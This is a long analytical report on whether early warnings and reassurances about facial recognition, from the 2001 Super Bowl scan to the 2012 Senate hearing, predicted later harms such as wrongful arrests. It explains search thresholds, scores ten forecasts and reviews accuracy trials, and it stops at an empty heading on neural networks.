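# How well early warnings about facial recognition harms predicted what happened

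## How face recognition works and how a warning can be scored

Face recognition software establishes or confirms who a person is from an image of their face. Casinos, police forces and driver licence offices began using it in the late 1990s, and people began arguing about its dangers almost at once. This report examines how much of what followed they foresaw. In *Super Bowl Surveillance*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Woodward (2001) accepted that the software would sometimes pick out the wrong person but expected that such errors "will most likely become rarer". In July 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, over bank thefts in North Dakota after a face recognition search returned her photograph, and she stayed in custody until Christmas Eve.

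*Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (ABC News, 2026), which took its details from the complaint in Lipps's $10 million lawsuit, reports that she had never been to North Dakota and that bank records eventually placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. Her case alone does not show that Woodward was wrong. He predicted that errors would become "rarer", and even a dozen such arrests cannot settle whether they did unless one also knows how many searches police ran. He also expected mistakes to fall because officers would have to confirm each match, so his prediction was as much about police work as about software. Judging his forecast, or those of people who feared worse, requires knowing how the software works and deciding what counts as a correct forecast.

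### What happens in a search

Some systems check a single claimed identity. A woman at the door of a secure building says she is Jane Doe, and the computer compares her face with the stored picture of Jane Doe. A one-to-many search is harder because it compares one face with a whole database to find out who the person is. Both the Lipps arrest and the Super Bowl scan that prompted Woodward's paper involved one-to-many searches.

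In early 2001 Charles Guenther, surveillance director of the Trump Marina casino in Atlantic City, demonstrated a face recognition system, as CBS News reported in *Smile! You're On Casino Camera* (2001). He aimed a concealed overhead camera at a man playing blackjack, zoomed in and froze the frame. Engineers call this picture of an unknown person the probe image. It can come from any source. In the Lipps case, according to her complaint, it came from a fake identity card that the thief had used. Instead of using a frozen frame, some systems scan people as they move past cameras, which is called live face recognition.

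The software then finds the face in the picture, crops it and corrects for size and lighting (Bowyer, *Face Recognition Technology*, 2004). From the cropped face it computes a string of numbers, the face template. In 2001 those numbers often described geometry, such as the distances and angles between the corners of the mouth, the nostrils and the corners of the eyes. Today's programs learn which numbers to compute. Developers train a neural network, a program with tens of millions of adjustable settings, on pairs of photographs. They adjust the settings so that the templates of two pictures of one person become more alike and those of pictures of two people become less alike. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains this training plainly.

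The program then compares the probe image's template with the stored templates and gives each pair a similarity score. Guenther had about 10,000 photographs of people whom police had arrested or casinos had thrown out, and he narrowed the search by typing "white", "male" and "21", for the card game. Two seconds later the computer returned 386 possible matches, nine to a screen, but none of them was the man at the table.

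A ranked set of similar faces like this is a candidate list, and its length depends on the threshold, the similarity score above which a system reports a match. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial systems, calls a search "identification" if the threshold is above zero and "investigation" if it is zero. With no threshold to filter the results, an investigation search returns the nearest faces in the database even if the person in the probe image isn't in it, so a detective who runs one always gets candidates.

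The system therefore depends heavily on the last step, the human check. Bowyer saw the whole system as a way to allocate scarce human attention, in which the computer selects the closest faces and an operator rejects those whose age, height or weight is wrong. This is a sensible design, and Woodward's optimism relied on it. The Federation of American Scientists is less confident, because the software is often better than people at telling faces apart and makes most of its errors on hard cases, where the person checking may well be unable to spot them.

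Bowyer points out that moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, and that reducing both takes better technology. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100. A thief's old mugshot scores 71 against a blurred picture from a shop camera, because he has aged and the light was poor. A photo of a stranger who resembles him scores 74. With the threshold at 80, the system reports nobody, and its failure to link two images of the thief is a missed match. If the operator lowers the threshold to 70, the system reports the thief but also the stranger. Reporting the stranger is a false match, because the system has treated two different people as the same person. No threshold returns the thief alone, because the stranger's score is higher.

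Airport trials gave an idea of how many true matches a system misses when it is set to make few false ones. In 2002 GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, collected results from pilots that the vendor Identix had run. At Palm Beach the testers tried to minimise false matches and got the rate down to 0.3 per cent, but the system missed 45 per cent of the matches it should have made. At Fresno the false match rate was between 1 and 5 per cent, and the system missed 5 to 15 per cent. The threshold does not explain all of that gap, since a display at Fresno also showed travellers when to stop in front of the camera.

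### Who was using it around 2001

Early users of face recognition included casinos and state driver licence offices. Three of Atlantic City's twelve casinos had the software, and one supplier claimed to have installed it in fifty casinos. Illinois had used it on driver licence photographs since 1999, according to *Buying Into Biometrics*, an article in the computer trade magazine CRN. GAO found that by late 2002 a search of the state's roughly 10 million images took less than 15 seconds. West Virginia's licence office wanted the software to catch people applying twice, but sources disagree about when it started. Woodward gives 1998, while CRN reports tests beginning in January 2002. Colorado's legislature approved face mapping of licence applicants in the spring of 2001. By July its members were having to defend the law because it let any government agency search the database, according to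 the Independence Institute (2001), a Colorado think tank.

Live systems got more attention. In October 1998 the east London borough of Newham unveiled a six-month pilot costing £60,000. It used 144 cameras in shopping centres, in underground stations and near schools, according to Statewatch's *UK* (1998). The system compared passers-by with a watch list, the set of people a live system's operators have told it to look for. *Face-recognition CCTV launched* (Burrell, 1998) reported that a match set off an alarm, and an officer in the control room decided whether to alert a patrol. The civil rights group Liberty objected at once. Supporters later credited the cameras with a fall in crime, while critics pointed out that face recognition had apparently led to no arrests.

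In January 2001, hidden cameras scanned about 100,000 people at the Super Bowl in Tampa, Florida. The system picked out 19 people with criminal histories, none of a "significant" kind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Cameras Scanned Crowd at Super Bowl for Criminals* (2001). Congressman Ed Markey complained that the government had checked the identities of 100,000 people. Bowyer thought this was a misunderstanding, since the system could name only people already on its watch list. A few months later, Tampa accepted a free one-year trial of face recognition software and set up scanners in Ybor City, a nightlife district, according to Vice (2016). Much of the American argument about face recognition formed around these two episodes.

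### Five questions for a forecast

A forecast about misuse contains several claims, and some can come true while others fail. Five questions separate them: what harm, done by whom, by what mechanism, when, and on what scale. Suppose someone had forecast in 2001 that by 2010 American landlords would buy copies of driver licence photographs, use them to identify people in pictures of rent strikes, and refuse flats to the strikers in hundreds of buildings a year. Suppose also that in 2014 reporters discovered thirty buildings where landlords had just started doing this, but with photographs from social media.

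1. What harm? People lost flats because a face search had tied them to a strike, as forecast.
2. Done by whom? Landlords, as forecast.
3. By what mechanism? Here the forecast was wrong, and in a way that matters to a legislator: a law sealing the licence database would have protected nobody.
4. When? About four years late.
5. On what scale? Reporters knew of thirty buildings, where the forecast had hundreds. That looks like an overestimate, but reporters find only some of what there is to find, so the honest answer is that nobody knows.

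The forecast was partly borne out. A forecast counts as borne out if every point its maker committed to proved correct, and as wrong if its central claim failed. The same questions apply to reassurances, in which a forecaster predicts that a specific harm will not occur or that a specific safeguard will work.

### Vagueness, hindsight and missing records

That rule has a loophole, because a vague forecast is hard to get wrong. A forecaster who writes "this could be abused" is right if abuse follows and not wrong if it doesn't. *Drawing a Blank*, the American Civil Liberties Union's report on the Tampa cameras, makes both weak and strong claims within a few lines. It says the technology "has the potential to" become an extremely intrusive part of American life, which no course of events could refute. It also says that surveillance systems rarely stay confined to their original purpose, and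 points to the move from looking for terrorists at the Super Bowl to looking for petty criminals and runaways in the streets. This spread of a system beyond its original purpose is called function creep. The second claim is a much better forecast because it contains a mechanism, and a city that kept its cameras to their first purpose for twenty years would count against it. It would be better still if it gave a date and named an actor.

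The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run forecasting tournaments for decades, complains in *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015) that pundits describe vivid scenarios without giving conditions, a time frame or a likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. Words of probability help little. Gardner (2015) notes in *Superforecasting* that someone who writes that a thing "might" happen could mean almost anything. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reports that when the forecasting firm Good Judgment asked workshop participants to turn "fair chance" into a number, their answers ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. Woodward's "most likely" is firmer than "might", but how much firmer is unclear.

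Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, accepts that an imprecise forecast can be judged if every reasonable reading of it gives the same answer. He contrasts a 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in 2000, which anyone can check, with a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which doesn't specify how accurate "reliable" is. Vagueness makes a warning poor evidence of foresight, but it seems unfair to treat it as a failing in the warning itself. Campaigners wanted the cameras gone, and a warning that persuades people may prevent what it predicts.

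Hindsight distorts the score in another way. Muehlhauser observes that people who think long-range forecasting works list a few old forecasts that now look prescient, while people who think it hopeless list a few that failed badly. With face recognition, the prescient forecasts are more likely to be remembered, because a wrongful arrest sends journalists looking for whoever predicted it. They have no such reason to look for the *Time* article, quoted by Bowyer, that called the Super Bowl system "disguise-proof". Facts can also change in later accounts. Fifteen years after the game, Vice reported that the 19 people in the crowd had outstanding warrants, which is more alarming than the unremarkable criminal histories in that week's newspaper report. It helps to go back to documents of the time and include doubts and reassurances along with alarms, but this is only a partial remedy, because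 anyone who lists old forecasts today already knows how things turned out. Such a list can show which sorts of claim held up and why, but it can't give a percentage for how often the worriers were right.

Some harms are never recorded. A wrongful arrest enters the record only if someone discovers that a face search led to it and the person arrested can prove the mistake and makes it public. Lipps had a lawyer and bank records. If someone who paid in cash pleaded guilty to get home sooner, the files would show a correct match. Stalking is even harder to detect, because a man who finds a woman's address from her photograph has every reason to hide how he did it. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. By June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) put the number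 at over a dozen. Both figures are minimums, since they leave out cases that never became public. A few proven cases are enough to show that a harm is real, but they reveal very little about how common it is, and a lack of recorded cases is weak evidence that a warning was wrong.

Even a complete count of harms would need a denominator, the number of searches or scans among which they occurred. The Federation of American Scientists reports that New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in their first five years using it. Dividing a dozen known errors by the national total of such arrests, if anyone had it, would give a small fraction, but not an error rate, because nobody has checked the other arrests for mistakes. Better software could prove Woodward's "rarer" right if he meant fewer errors per search, but it might prove him wrong if he meant fewer people wrongly accused.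 Police who trust a more accurate system run more searches with it, so the total number of mistakes can rise while the error rate falls.

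## What was predicted between 2001 and 2014

In the arguments over face recognition in these years, campaigners wanted a public hearing or a ban, companies wanted contracts, and senators wanted commitments from officials. Few were interested in forecasting for its own sake, so their predictions are mixed with demands, sales talk and legal analysis, and many are hedged with "could" or "might". Ten are definite enough to check, of which seven are warnings or doubts and three are reassurances.

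### After the Super Bowl

Four days after the Super Bowl, Howard Simon and Michael Pheneger of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote to Tampa's mayor and the chairman of its city council (ACLU, 2001). They accepted that people have less privacy in public, but doubted that fans would accept a "computerized police lineup as a condition of admission". They spent most of the rest of the letter asking questions, including who had authorised the scan and whether the police had compared the crowd with convicted criminals or with mere suspects. They also asked whether officers would have ejected, followed or arrested anyone the system found, and on what grounds.

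The two men came closest to a forecast when they urged control of the technology "before we become a society under constant surveillance", but they gave no date and did not say who would do the watching. They were asking for the documents that might have let them say more.

In March, Thomas Colatosti, the head of Viisage, faced a hostile audience at a conference on computers and privacy in Cambridge, Massachusetts, according to a summary of CNET's coverage posted by the ACLU (2001). His company had supplied the Super Bowl system, which he said had thrown away every image that didn't match a criminal record. When asked, he said he wouldn't build a database of everyone at a public event even if money were no object. "The great advantage of face recognition is that it's impartial," he said. Barry Steinhardt of the ACLU replied that operators of surveillance cameras already concentrated on people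 of colour and, because most operators were men, on women. Both could have been right, since Colatosti was talking about the software and Steinhardt about the people who aim the cameras.

Woodward, whose RAND paper followed in May, approved of the Super Bowl scan. He thought it almost certainly constitutional, because the Supreme Court had held that people cannot reasonably expect privacy in features they constantly show to the public, such as the face and the voice. But he worried about what might happen as the technology advanced. He described a scenario in which the authorities put him on a watch list and cameras pick him out on the subway, at his office, at a cash machine, at his doctor's and at a political rally. The authorities then add the faces of everybody else at the rally to the list. They need not know who these people are, because they can search the database for each person's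 earlier movements and work out an identity from those.

The harm in this scenario comes from stored images. A system that discards every face it fails to match, as Colatosti said his did, could not reconstruct where a stranger had been last month. Linked databases would increase the harm, and Woodward's account of them is an early description of function creep. He thought a database built to find terrorists at a sporting event could "easily be interlinked" with others that list people who owe child support or have overdue library books. The government would then hold far more information than it needed, and a leak or an unauthorised search would do more harm. He called the tracking a "theoretical possibility" and put no date on it. He added in a note that a private company could probably track people in public in the same way without breaching existing privacy law.

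He stated his reassurances more firmly than his warnings. He expected fewer false matches and thought officers would catch the rest. He also thought the software would be fairer than the police. He argued that officers looking for an African American suspect sometimes stop far too many African American men, whereas the software compares facial geometry and ignores skin colour, hairstyle and dress. Recognition would become "human-free" and so avoid many human flaws. Racial profiling was controversial in 2001, so this was a serious point in the technology's favour.

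But this argument is about what the program measures, not whether it measures everybody's face equally well or whom the police choose to look for. It is also hard to reconcile with Woodward's other reassurance, that officers would catch the software's mistakes, because those officers bring back the prejudices he wanted the software to remove.

He proposed safeguards: a stated reason for holding each kind of information, limits on how long to keep it, clear criteria for watch lists, a log of who searched and why, stiff criminal penalties for leaks, and perhaps a citizens' oversight committee. These address his fears about tracking, but his claims about errors and prejudice don't depend on them.

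In 2001 Philip Agre, an academic at the University of California, Los Angeles, published an essay against face recognition in public places. Campaigners later reprinted its opening as *Your Face Is Not a Bar Code* (2019). He urged people to decide on the technology at once, "before the practice becomes entrenched and people start getting hurt". According to the abstract of a Hungarian translation, *Az arcunk nem vonalkód*, he thought privacy, human dignity and democracy were at risk. He predicted that people would be hurt after use became routine, but in the reprinted opening he gives no dates and does not say who would hurt whom.

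### Tampa's police files

In January 2002 Steinhardt and his colleague Jay Stanley published the ACLU's report on Tampa, which offered far more evidence than the previous year's letter. They began with police misuse of a comparable tool. In July 2001 the Detroit Free Press had reported that Michigan officers were using a police database to help themselves or their friends stalk women, threaten motorists, track estranged spouses and intimidate political opponents. Stanley and Steinhardt concluded that surveillance tools "will inevitably be abused".

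This is a good way to make a forecast, because it relies on what bad officers had done with the nearest existing tool rather than on guesses about what they might do with a camera. The analogy is imperfect, since an officer usually needs a name or a number plate to look somebody up in an ordinary police database, while a face search would also expose a woman whose name he didn't know. If anything, that difference makes the forecast more worrying. The two authors added that they had no evidence of misuse in Tampa.

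Stanley and Steinhardt had better local evidence for function creep in the police department's guidelines. Officers could add someone's photograph to the Ybor City watch list if the person was wanted, had a criminal record, or might provide "valuable intelligence" if contacted. The list could therefore include people who were neither wanted nor had a record. The department reasoned that 20 per cent of criminals commit 80 per cent of crimes and hoped to spot those people before they offended again. Stanley and Steinhardt feared that the country would "slide down that road" through small decisions by local police departments, without ever debating it. They specified who would drive the change and how, but again not when.

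Stanley and Steinhardt's main argument was that facial recognition didn't work. Two government studies had found that it performed poorly even when people faced the camera under bright lights. The immigration service had tried to use it to identify people in cars at the Mexican border and given up. Richard Smith, a security consultant, had tested the software Tampa used and found that glasses and changes in lighting, camera angle or expression caused errors. Police logs from Ybor City contained no correct identifications. Stanley and Steinhardt urged other cities that had voted for such systems, including Virginia Beach and Palm Springs, not to waste their money.

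In 2004 the computer scientist Kevin Bowyer argued that the ACLU seemed to be contradicting itself, because a technology that doesn't work can't be much of a threat to privacy, and one that threatens privacy must have some use to the police. He allowed that the software might fail now and succeed later, in which case the warnings about abuse would apply later too. He didn't discuss the feared harms that happen because the software is bad. A false match hurts an innocent person, and a city that keeps a useless system out of pride goes on making such mistakes. Stanley and Steinhardt had described that as their worst case, in which police keep the cameras because they have invested in them or because a grant pays for them, and meanwhile discover "even more frightening uses".

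### Networks, crowds and large databases

Bowyer took no side for or against deployment, but most of the public already supported it. In a poll just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, 86 per cent of Americans supported using face recognition to look for suspected terrorists at public events, and six months later 81 per cent still did. Bowyer thought abuse was easy to imagine if a single officer could add pictures to a watch list without anyone's approval. A suspicious husband or wife might track a spouse, and a candidate for office might want to know whom an opponent was visiting. He said such abuses were not new, and that the rules on wiretaps would be a good starting point for preventing them.

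Bowyer's other scenario starts with a traveller who crosses the border from Canada. A camera there recognises him and the system passes his picture to the motorway toll booths, which pass it to the airport, and each sighting is reported to a central office. Bowyer guessed that people would think this reasonable for a foreigner suspected of terrorism but outrageous for someone who had only criticised the government, although the technology is the same in both cases. He doubted that face recognition deserved all the attention, because credit cards, mobile phones and satellite navigation might already reveal more about a person's movements.

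Bowyer was blunter about errors than either Woodward or the ACLU. When a newspaper called a false match a "glitch", implying that programmers could remove it, he replied that false matches are an inescapable part of the technology and that nobody should encourage the public to expect perfection. His view is consistent with Woodward's forecast that false matches would become rarer, but not with the hope that they would disappear.

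In 2009 Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum surveyed the field for New York University. Jennifer Lynch, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, drew on their survey in written evidence to the US Senate, *What Facial Recognition Technology Means for Privacy and Civil Liberties* (Lynch, 2012). She reported that they found the software did badly at picking a face out of a crowd in uncontrolled conditions, and that they thought an accurate system was unlikely to become an "operational reality for the foreseeable future". One of their reasons was that many people look alike, so the more faces a database holds, the more likely a search is to match someone who merely resembles the person in the picture.

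Lynch took two more points from the survey that bear on Woodward's reassurances. The first was that false matches might fall more heavily on some ethnic groups, whose members would then have to prove they were not the person the computer had picked. The second was a warning from Peter Schaar, Germany's data protection commissioner, that false matches "render innocent people suspects for a time", because the authorities must check them. Lynch thought a list of several candidates would not solve this, because the police might bring in everyone on it for questioning, including the innocent.

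### The Senate hearing of July 2012

Five of the ten forecasts come wholly or partly from a Senate hearing on 18 July 2012. Senator Al Franken of Minnesota questioned the FBI, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, which protects American consumers), Facebook, a manufacturer, a sheriff and several critics. The U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee published the transcript as *What Facial Recognition Technology Means for Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2014).

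Maneesha Mithal, who oversaw privacy work at the FTC, asked the senators to imagine a stranger photographing them in the street with a smartphone and learning their names, where they lived, what they had paid for their houses and who their close friends were. She said this was "not far from becoming a reality" because cameras had improved and people were uploading billions of pictures to Facebook, often with names attached, so a company no longer needed to buy a collection of identified faces. She also said an app that could do this in a bar would put people in physical danger.

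Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon University, whose team had identified about a third of the students it photographed on a campus, was just as definite, saying that a phone which reminds you of someone's name at a party "will also tell a stalker in a bar where you live". He saw two obstacles. The first was that comparing one face with those of 300 million Americans took hours of computing, but computers were getting faster, and he would not guarantee that the task would still be impossible in five years. The second was the restraint of companies that let people identify only their friends, which he also expected to weaken. He listed the times since 2006 when Facebook had changed its settings so that users shared more.

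Brian Martin, research director at MorphoTrust, which made face recognition systems for the government, disagreed about the timing. Franken asked him about a man who photographs a woman in a bar and wants to learn where she lives. Martin answered that the bar would be dark and that she wouldn't be facing the camera. Franken pointed out that the man could ask her for a picture and use the flash. Martin replied, "What is the data base that you are going to search against?"

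Mithal's forecast depended on someone collecting huge numbers of named faces and letting the public search them. Facebook already had the faces, but Rob Sherman, its privacy manager, testified that its software compared a picture only with those of the user's friends and could not identify "random strangers". When Franken asked for an assurance that the company would never sell or share its face templates, Sherman said it was difficult to know what Facebook would look like in five or ten years. Franken thought this was a fair answer and a reason for Congress to consider a law.

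Martin did not believe anyone would be able to identify passers-by from a database of hundreds of millions within "the next several years". He expected it to take a couple of decades for pictures taken in poor conditions to become much easier to match.

Franken's own fears were mostly about the police. The FBI had started a pilot scheme that February, in which officers submitted an image of a face and received a list of possible matches from 12.8 million mug shots. Franken worried that police would use it to identify protesters and single them out for arrest and prosecution. FBI rules limited searches to a "criminal justice purpose", but blocking a pavement or the entrance to a building was technically a crime in all three states that had joined the pilot, and an officer could say that almost any demonstration did this. Franken also had a slide from the FBI's presentations that illustrated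 the technology with a picture of a political rally.

Jerome Pender, the FBI official responsible, said the database "absolutely will be limited" to mug shots and criminal records, and that pictures sent in by officers would never be added to it. Every reply would carry a warning that the results were leads and not identifications. To protect protesters, he said, the regulations listed nine permitted activities, and an officer had to be able to name the one a search served. An officer who used a blocked pavement as a pretext for a search would be breaking the rules. Local agencies had to audit their searches every year, the FBI would audit the agencies every three years, and penalties ranged from a letter to a criminal charge.

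This reassurance was more detailed than Woodward's, with a mechanism that outsiders could inspect. But Pender conceded under questioning that he could not think of a rule that explicitly barred use at a political event. The FBI also had not yet audited any face searches, since it was still working out how to do so.

Lynch had also found documents that conflicted with the promise about mug shots. The FBI's 2008 privacy assessment allowed for photographs from private security cameras and of crowds. An FBI presentation listed identifying people in "public datasets" as a goal, and the bureau was developing a way to search its criminal records and its records on job applicants together. She feared that people might end up in the database for being "in the wrong place at the wrong time", such as at a protest. Larry Amerson, an Alabama sheriff about to give his deputies the technology, saw no such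 danger. He told Franken that honest people going about their business "are not of interest to us", so he would search mug shots but not driver licence photographs. According to Lynch, the FBI had already used North Carolina's licence photographs to look for criminals.

Franken raised false identification only briefly. He mentioned that the Justice Department had spent $1.4 million developing binoculars that could recognise a face in a crowd, and said it was easy to imagine officers using them on innocent people when all they had to do was look. No law required them to suspect anyone first. Martin said that, with good photographs, the best programs could confirm that two pictures showed the same person 99.7 per cent of the time and would wrongly match two strangers about once in a thousand comparisons. A one-to-many search in effect repeats that comparison for each photograph, so at that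 error rate a search of a million photographs would return about a thousand wrong people unless the operator raised the threshold. Martin said that for this reason a person almost always checks the results.

Senator Jeff Sessions of Alabama, a former federal prosecutor, was the sceptic at the hearing. He said the police had the fingerprints of virtually every criminal in America but very few faces, and presumably had no pictures of most foreign terrorists. He recalled that Tom Ridge, on leaving his post as secretary of homeland security, had advised his successor to "emphasize the fingerprint". Sessions thought face recognition would need "many years" to compete in basic police work. Unlike Stanley and Steinhardt, who had doubted the software, he doubted the collection of pictures, which a government can enlarge without any scientific advance. Amerson told the hearing that some systems were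 already as accurate as fingerprints and took seconds where fingerprints took hours or days.

### Apps, glasses and Joseph Atick

Mithal had promised guidance for companies within months, and the FTC issued it later in 2012. She said the guidance would apply three principles: privacy by design, simpler choices for consumers and more openness. But she would not commit the agency to Franken's rule that companies must ask people before making templates of their faces. Yana Welinder, a lawyer for the foundation behind Wikipedia, thought the FTC had focused on the wrong thing. Welinder (2014), in *Facing Real-Time Identification in Mobile Apps & Wearable Computers*, argued that regulators should restrict harmful uses, whatever the technology, and leave useful applications alone.

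She nonetheless described the harm more precisely than Mithal had. A face recognition app shows its privacy notice to the person who installs it, but a stranger whose face it reads never sees the notice and may not know that anyone has photographed her. If the user posts the picture, it can include the time and place, and it shows what she was doing and with whom. People who had switched off location tracking on their own phones could still have their movements recorded on other people's. Computer glasses would make this harder to notice. Google had announced in 2013 that it would not approve face recognition apps for its Glass headset, but developers were already writing them.

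One such app, NameTag, alarmed Joseph Atick, a physicist who had co-founded Visionics, the company whose software Tampa used in Ybor City. *Never Forgetting a Face* (Singer, 2014) reports that in 2001 he told journalists a competitor's scan of the Super Bowl crowd was not responsible use. After 11 September he went to Washington to sell the technology as a defence against terrorism. "Terror is not faceless," he said on television, when the software worked poorly outside controlled settings. A French military contractor bought most of his company in 2011 for about $1.5 billion, and his share came to tens of millions.

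By 2014 Atick feared that the industry was "basically robbing everyone of their anonymity". He didn't much mind a licence office that openly scanned drivers to catch fraud. He worried about companies quietly collecting faces, strangers looking each other up, and governments taking the data that companies had gathered. He based this last concern on the intelligence documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Woodward had imagined the state building the database itself, while Atick thought businesses would build it first. He wanted companies to post notices, ask permission and use each face template only for its agreed purpose. Others in the industry thought him an alarmist, and one chief executive wrote that guidelines "could kill investment". Atick still worked as an industry consultant, so he had no obvious commercial reason to give the warning, although he had already made his fortune.

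### The ten forecasts

| No. | Forecast | Source and date | Harm | Actor | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People with official access will use it to stalk or intimidate | ACLU, January 2002 | Stalking, threats | Police officers and others with access | Private use of an official system, as with Michigan's police database |
| 2 | A stranger with a phone will be able to get your name and address | Mithal to the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee, July 2012 | Lost anonymity, physical danger | Any member of the public | An app that searches named photographs from the internet |
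| 3 | Governments will identify people at political rallies and follow them | Woodward, May 2001; Franken at the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee, July 2012 | Tracking, selective arrest | Police, FBI | Stored images, linked databases, searches of protesters' pictures |
| 4 | Systems justified by terrorism will spread to petty offences, and agencies will link their databases | Woodward, May 2001; ACLU, January 2002 | Surveillance of people who pose no serious threat | Police and other agencies | Function creep through small local decisions |
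| 5 | Police will falsely identify innocent people | Franken at the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee, July 2012 | Wrongful suspicion | Police | Searches on people whom nobody suspects |
| 6 | It works too badly to be worth deploying | ACLU, January 2002 | Wasted money, false security | Police departments that buy it | Lighting, angles and glasses defeat the software |
| 7 | It will take many years to rival fingerprints | Sessions at the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee, July 2012 | None; a doubt about usefulness | Police | Too few faces on file |
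| 8 | False matches will grow rarer, and officers will catch them | Woodward, May 2001 | Denies that misidentification will remain a serious problem | Developers, police | Better software and a human check |
| 9 | Machine matching will be free of racial prejudice | Woodward, May 2001 | Denies racial bias | Software in police hands | Measures facial geometry and ignores skin colour |
| 10 | The FBI's rules will hold: only mug shots in the database, results used only as leads, no use against protesters | Pender to the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee, July 2012 | Denies misuse | FBI and partner agencies | Written agreements, audits, penalties |

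This section leaves out Sherman's assurance about strangers because he declined to say it would hold in the future. It also leaves out Bowyer, Lynch, Welinder and Atick, who added detail and argument to forecasts that others had made first or more plainly.

Several predictions need a fair reading before anyone can score them. Franken said only that the technology "could" lead to abuse, depending on whether Congress and the FBI added protections. The sensible reading is that he expected protesters and innocent people to suffer at least sometimes if nobody acted. Stanley and Steinhardt's claim for the ACLU that the technology doesn't work was about the software of 2002. It would be unfair to judge that claim against all later software, though they never suggested when a city might reconsider the technology.

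Dates are even rarer. Sessions said "many years" and Mithal said "not far", and either phrase could cover a wide range of dates. Woodward and the ACLU gave no dates, and Franken said only that reliable identification of strangers would eventually arrive. None of the ten forecasts gives a number of victims, searches or cities, so we can judge them on scale only by checking whether a harm turned out to be rare or common, and whether the forecaster had led people to expect the opposite.

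## What accuracy tests showed

Four of the ten forecasts concern the software: whether it worked well enough to be worth buying (forecast 6), would soon rival fingerprints (7), would make fewer mistakes over time (8) and would be free of racial bias (9). Police, airports and government scientists have measured its errors since 2001, so the evidence is far better than for stalking or wrongful arrest.

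### Tampa and Palm Beach

Tampa police began scanning faces in Ybor City on 29 June 2001. Logs that the ACLU obtained record 14 alerts on four days in July, all of them false. Officers caught the errors, but the cases were easy. Two alerts matched a passer-by with a photograph of someone of the opposite sex, and in three more the officers could see at once that the age, weight or some other feature was wrong.

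The logs contain much less evidence about missed matches. Nobody knew how many people on the watch list walked through Ybor City that month, and perhaps none did. The cameras also missed most of the crowd, because an operator had to zoom in on a face before the software could read it. On the night a newspaper reporter visited, the operator captured 457 faces on a street that drew about 125,000 people on a typical Friday. At that rate, fewer than four faces in every thousand, even perfect software would have missed nearly everyone on the watch list who was there.

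The log sheets are blank after 20 July. Stanley and Steinhardt suggested that either the department had raised the threshold to stop the false alarms, which would also have made it harder to find anyone, or officers had decided to record only genuine matches and had found none. The police took the system out of service on 11 August. A detective said this was because police districts had changed and new officers had to be trained, but Stanley and Steinhardt doubted that a department would leave a useful tool idle for that reason.

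Palm Beach airport ran a better test, because the testers knew whom the system should match. In March and April 2002 they loaded 250 photographs into a database and had 15 airport employees pass through a security checkpoint. According to the county's summary, which Bowyer reprinted, the system matched the employees in 455 of 958 attempts, or 47 per cent, slightly worse than the vendor's figures that GAO had collected. It raised false alarms on about 0.4 per cent of the roughly 10,000 faces it captured each day. It did much worse when an employee's head was turned 15 to 30 degrees from the camera, and glare from glasses and tinted lenses also caused it to miss matches.

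The practical effect of a 0.4 per cent false-alert rate depends on the base rate, the share of people in the crowd whom the police want. Suppose that one of the 5,000 travellers who pass the checkpoint each day is on the watch list. The system has a 47 per cent chance of spotting him, so on average it raises about half a true alert a day, along with about 40 false ones (0.4 per cent of 10,000 face captures). Officers who respond to every alert will therefore question more than 80 innocent people for each wanted person they find.

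That calculation slightly understates the system's performance, because it captured each traveller about twice. If the two attempts were independent, the chance of spotting the wanted man would rise to about 72 per cent, and officers would question about 55 innocent people for each wanted person spotted. But one wanted person a day is a high estimate for a regional airport. If one came through each month, staff would deal with about 1,200 false alarms for every wanted traveller, and the system could still miss that person.

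An ACLU representative called the Palm Beach results a disaster. Bowyer was less negative, arguing that a fifty-fifty chance of detection might be enough to keep a terrorist away, and that several checkpoints would improve the odds. Someone with a one in two chance of getting past one camera would have a one in four chance of getting past two. Bowyer acknowledged that this holds only if the failures are random. They may not be, since tinted glasses could cause the system to miss the same person at every checkpoint. Extra checkpoints would also produce more false alarms.

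### Slow progress until 2013

Ten years later, the software still missed more people when it searched larger databases. After the 2012 hearing, Senator Franken sent Brian Martin of MorphoTrust written questions about error rates. Martin's replies, in *Questions for the Record from U.S. Senator Al Franken* (2012), were less optimistic than his testimony. He cited a 2010 NIST test on FBI photographs, with the threshold set so that one search in a thousand raised a false alarm. At that setting, the software missed about 25 per cent of the people it should have found in a database of 10,000, and about 43 per cent in a database of 1.6 million.

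Misses rise with the size of the database because the operator has to raise the threshold to limit false alarms. Searching a million faces with only one false alarm per thousand searches requires a threshold that at most one in a billion comparisons between strangers will pass. Many genuine matches also fail at that threshold. Martin's remedy was to ignore the threshold and have a person look through the ten nearest faces, which found the right one more than 95 per cent of the time.

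By 2012, facial recognition software could help a patient detective who had a good photograph, but it was still unreliable on images of crowds. Martin cited one vendor whose success rate fell from 93 per cent on controlled pictures to 54 per cent on webcam pictures. He put the share of missed matches at between 10 and 100 per cent for people photographed from a distance without their knowledge.

The following June, IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance, reviewed a feature that MIT's *Technology Review* had published just before 11 September 2001 on surveillance systems it said would soon change the world. *Failed* (2013) found that almost none of the feature's claims had come true. Most had little to do with identifying faces. They included floors that recognise people by their footsteps, cameras that read emotions, and a sensor that tells people apart by the colour spectrum of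 their skin. IPVM marked most of these "science fiction", and mocked the ACLU for saying in 2001 that the technology was developing at the speed of light.

IPVM's judgement was fair for 2013, and its author acknowledged that things would change over time. But he judged the difficulty of the problem by twelve years of failure, when the hard part of recognizing faces was nearly solved.

### Neural networks and the NIST tests

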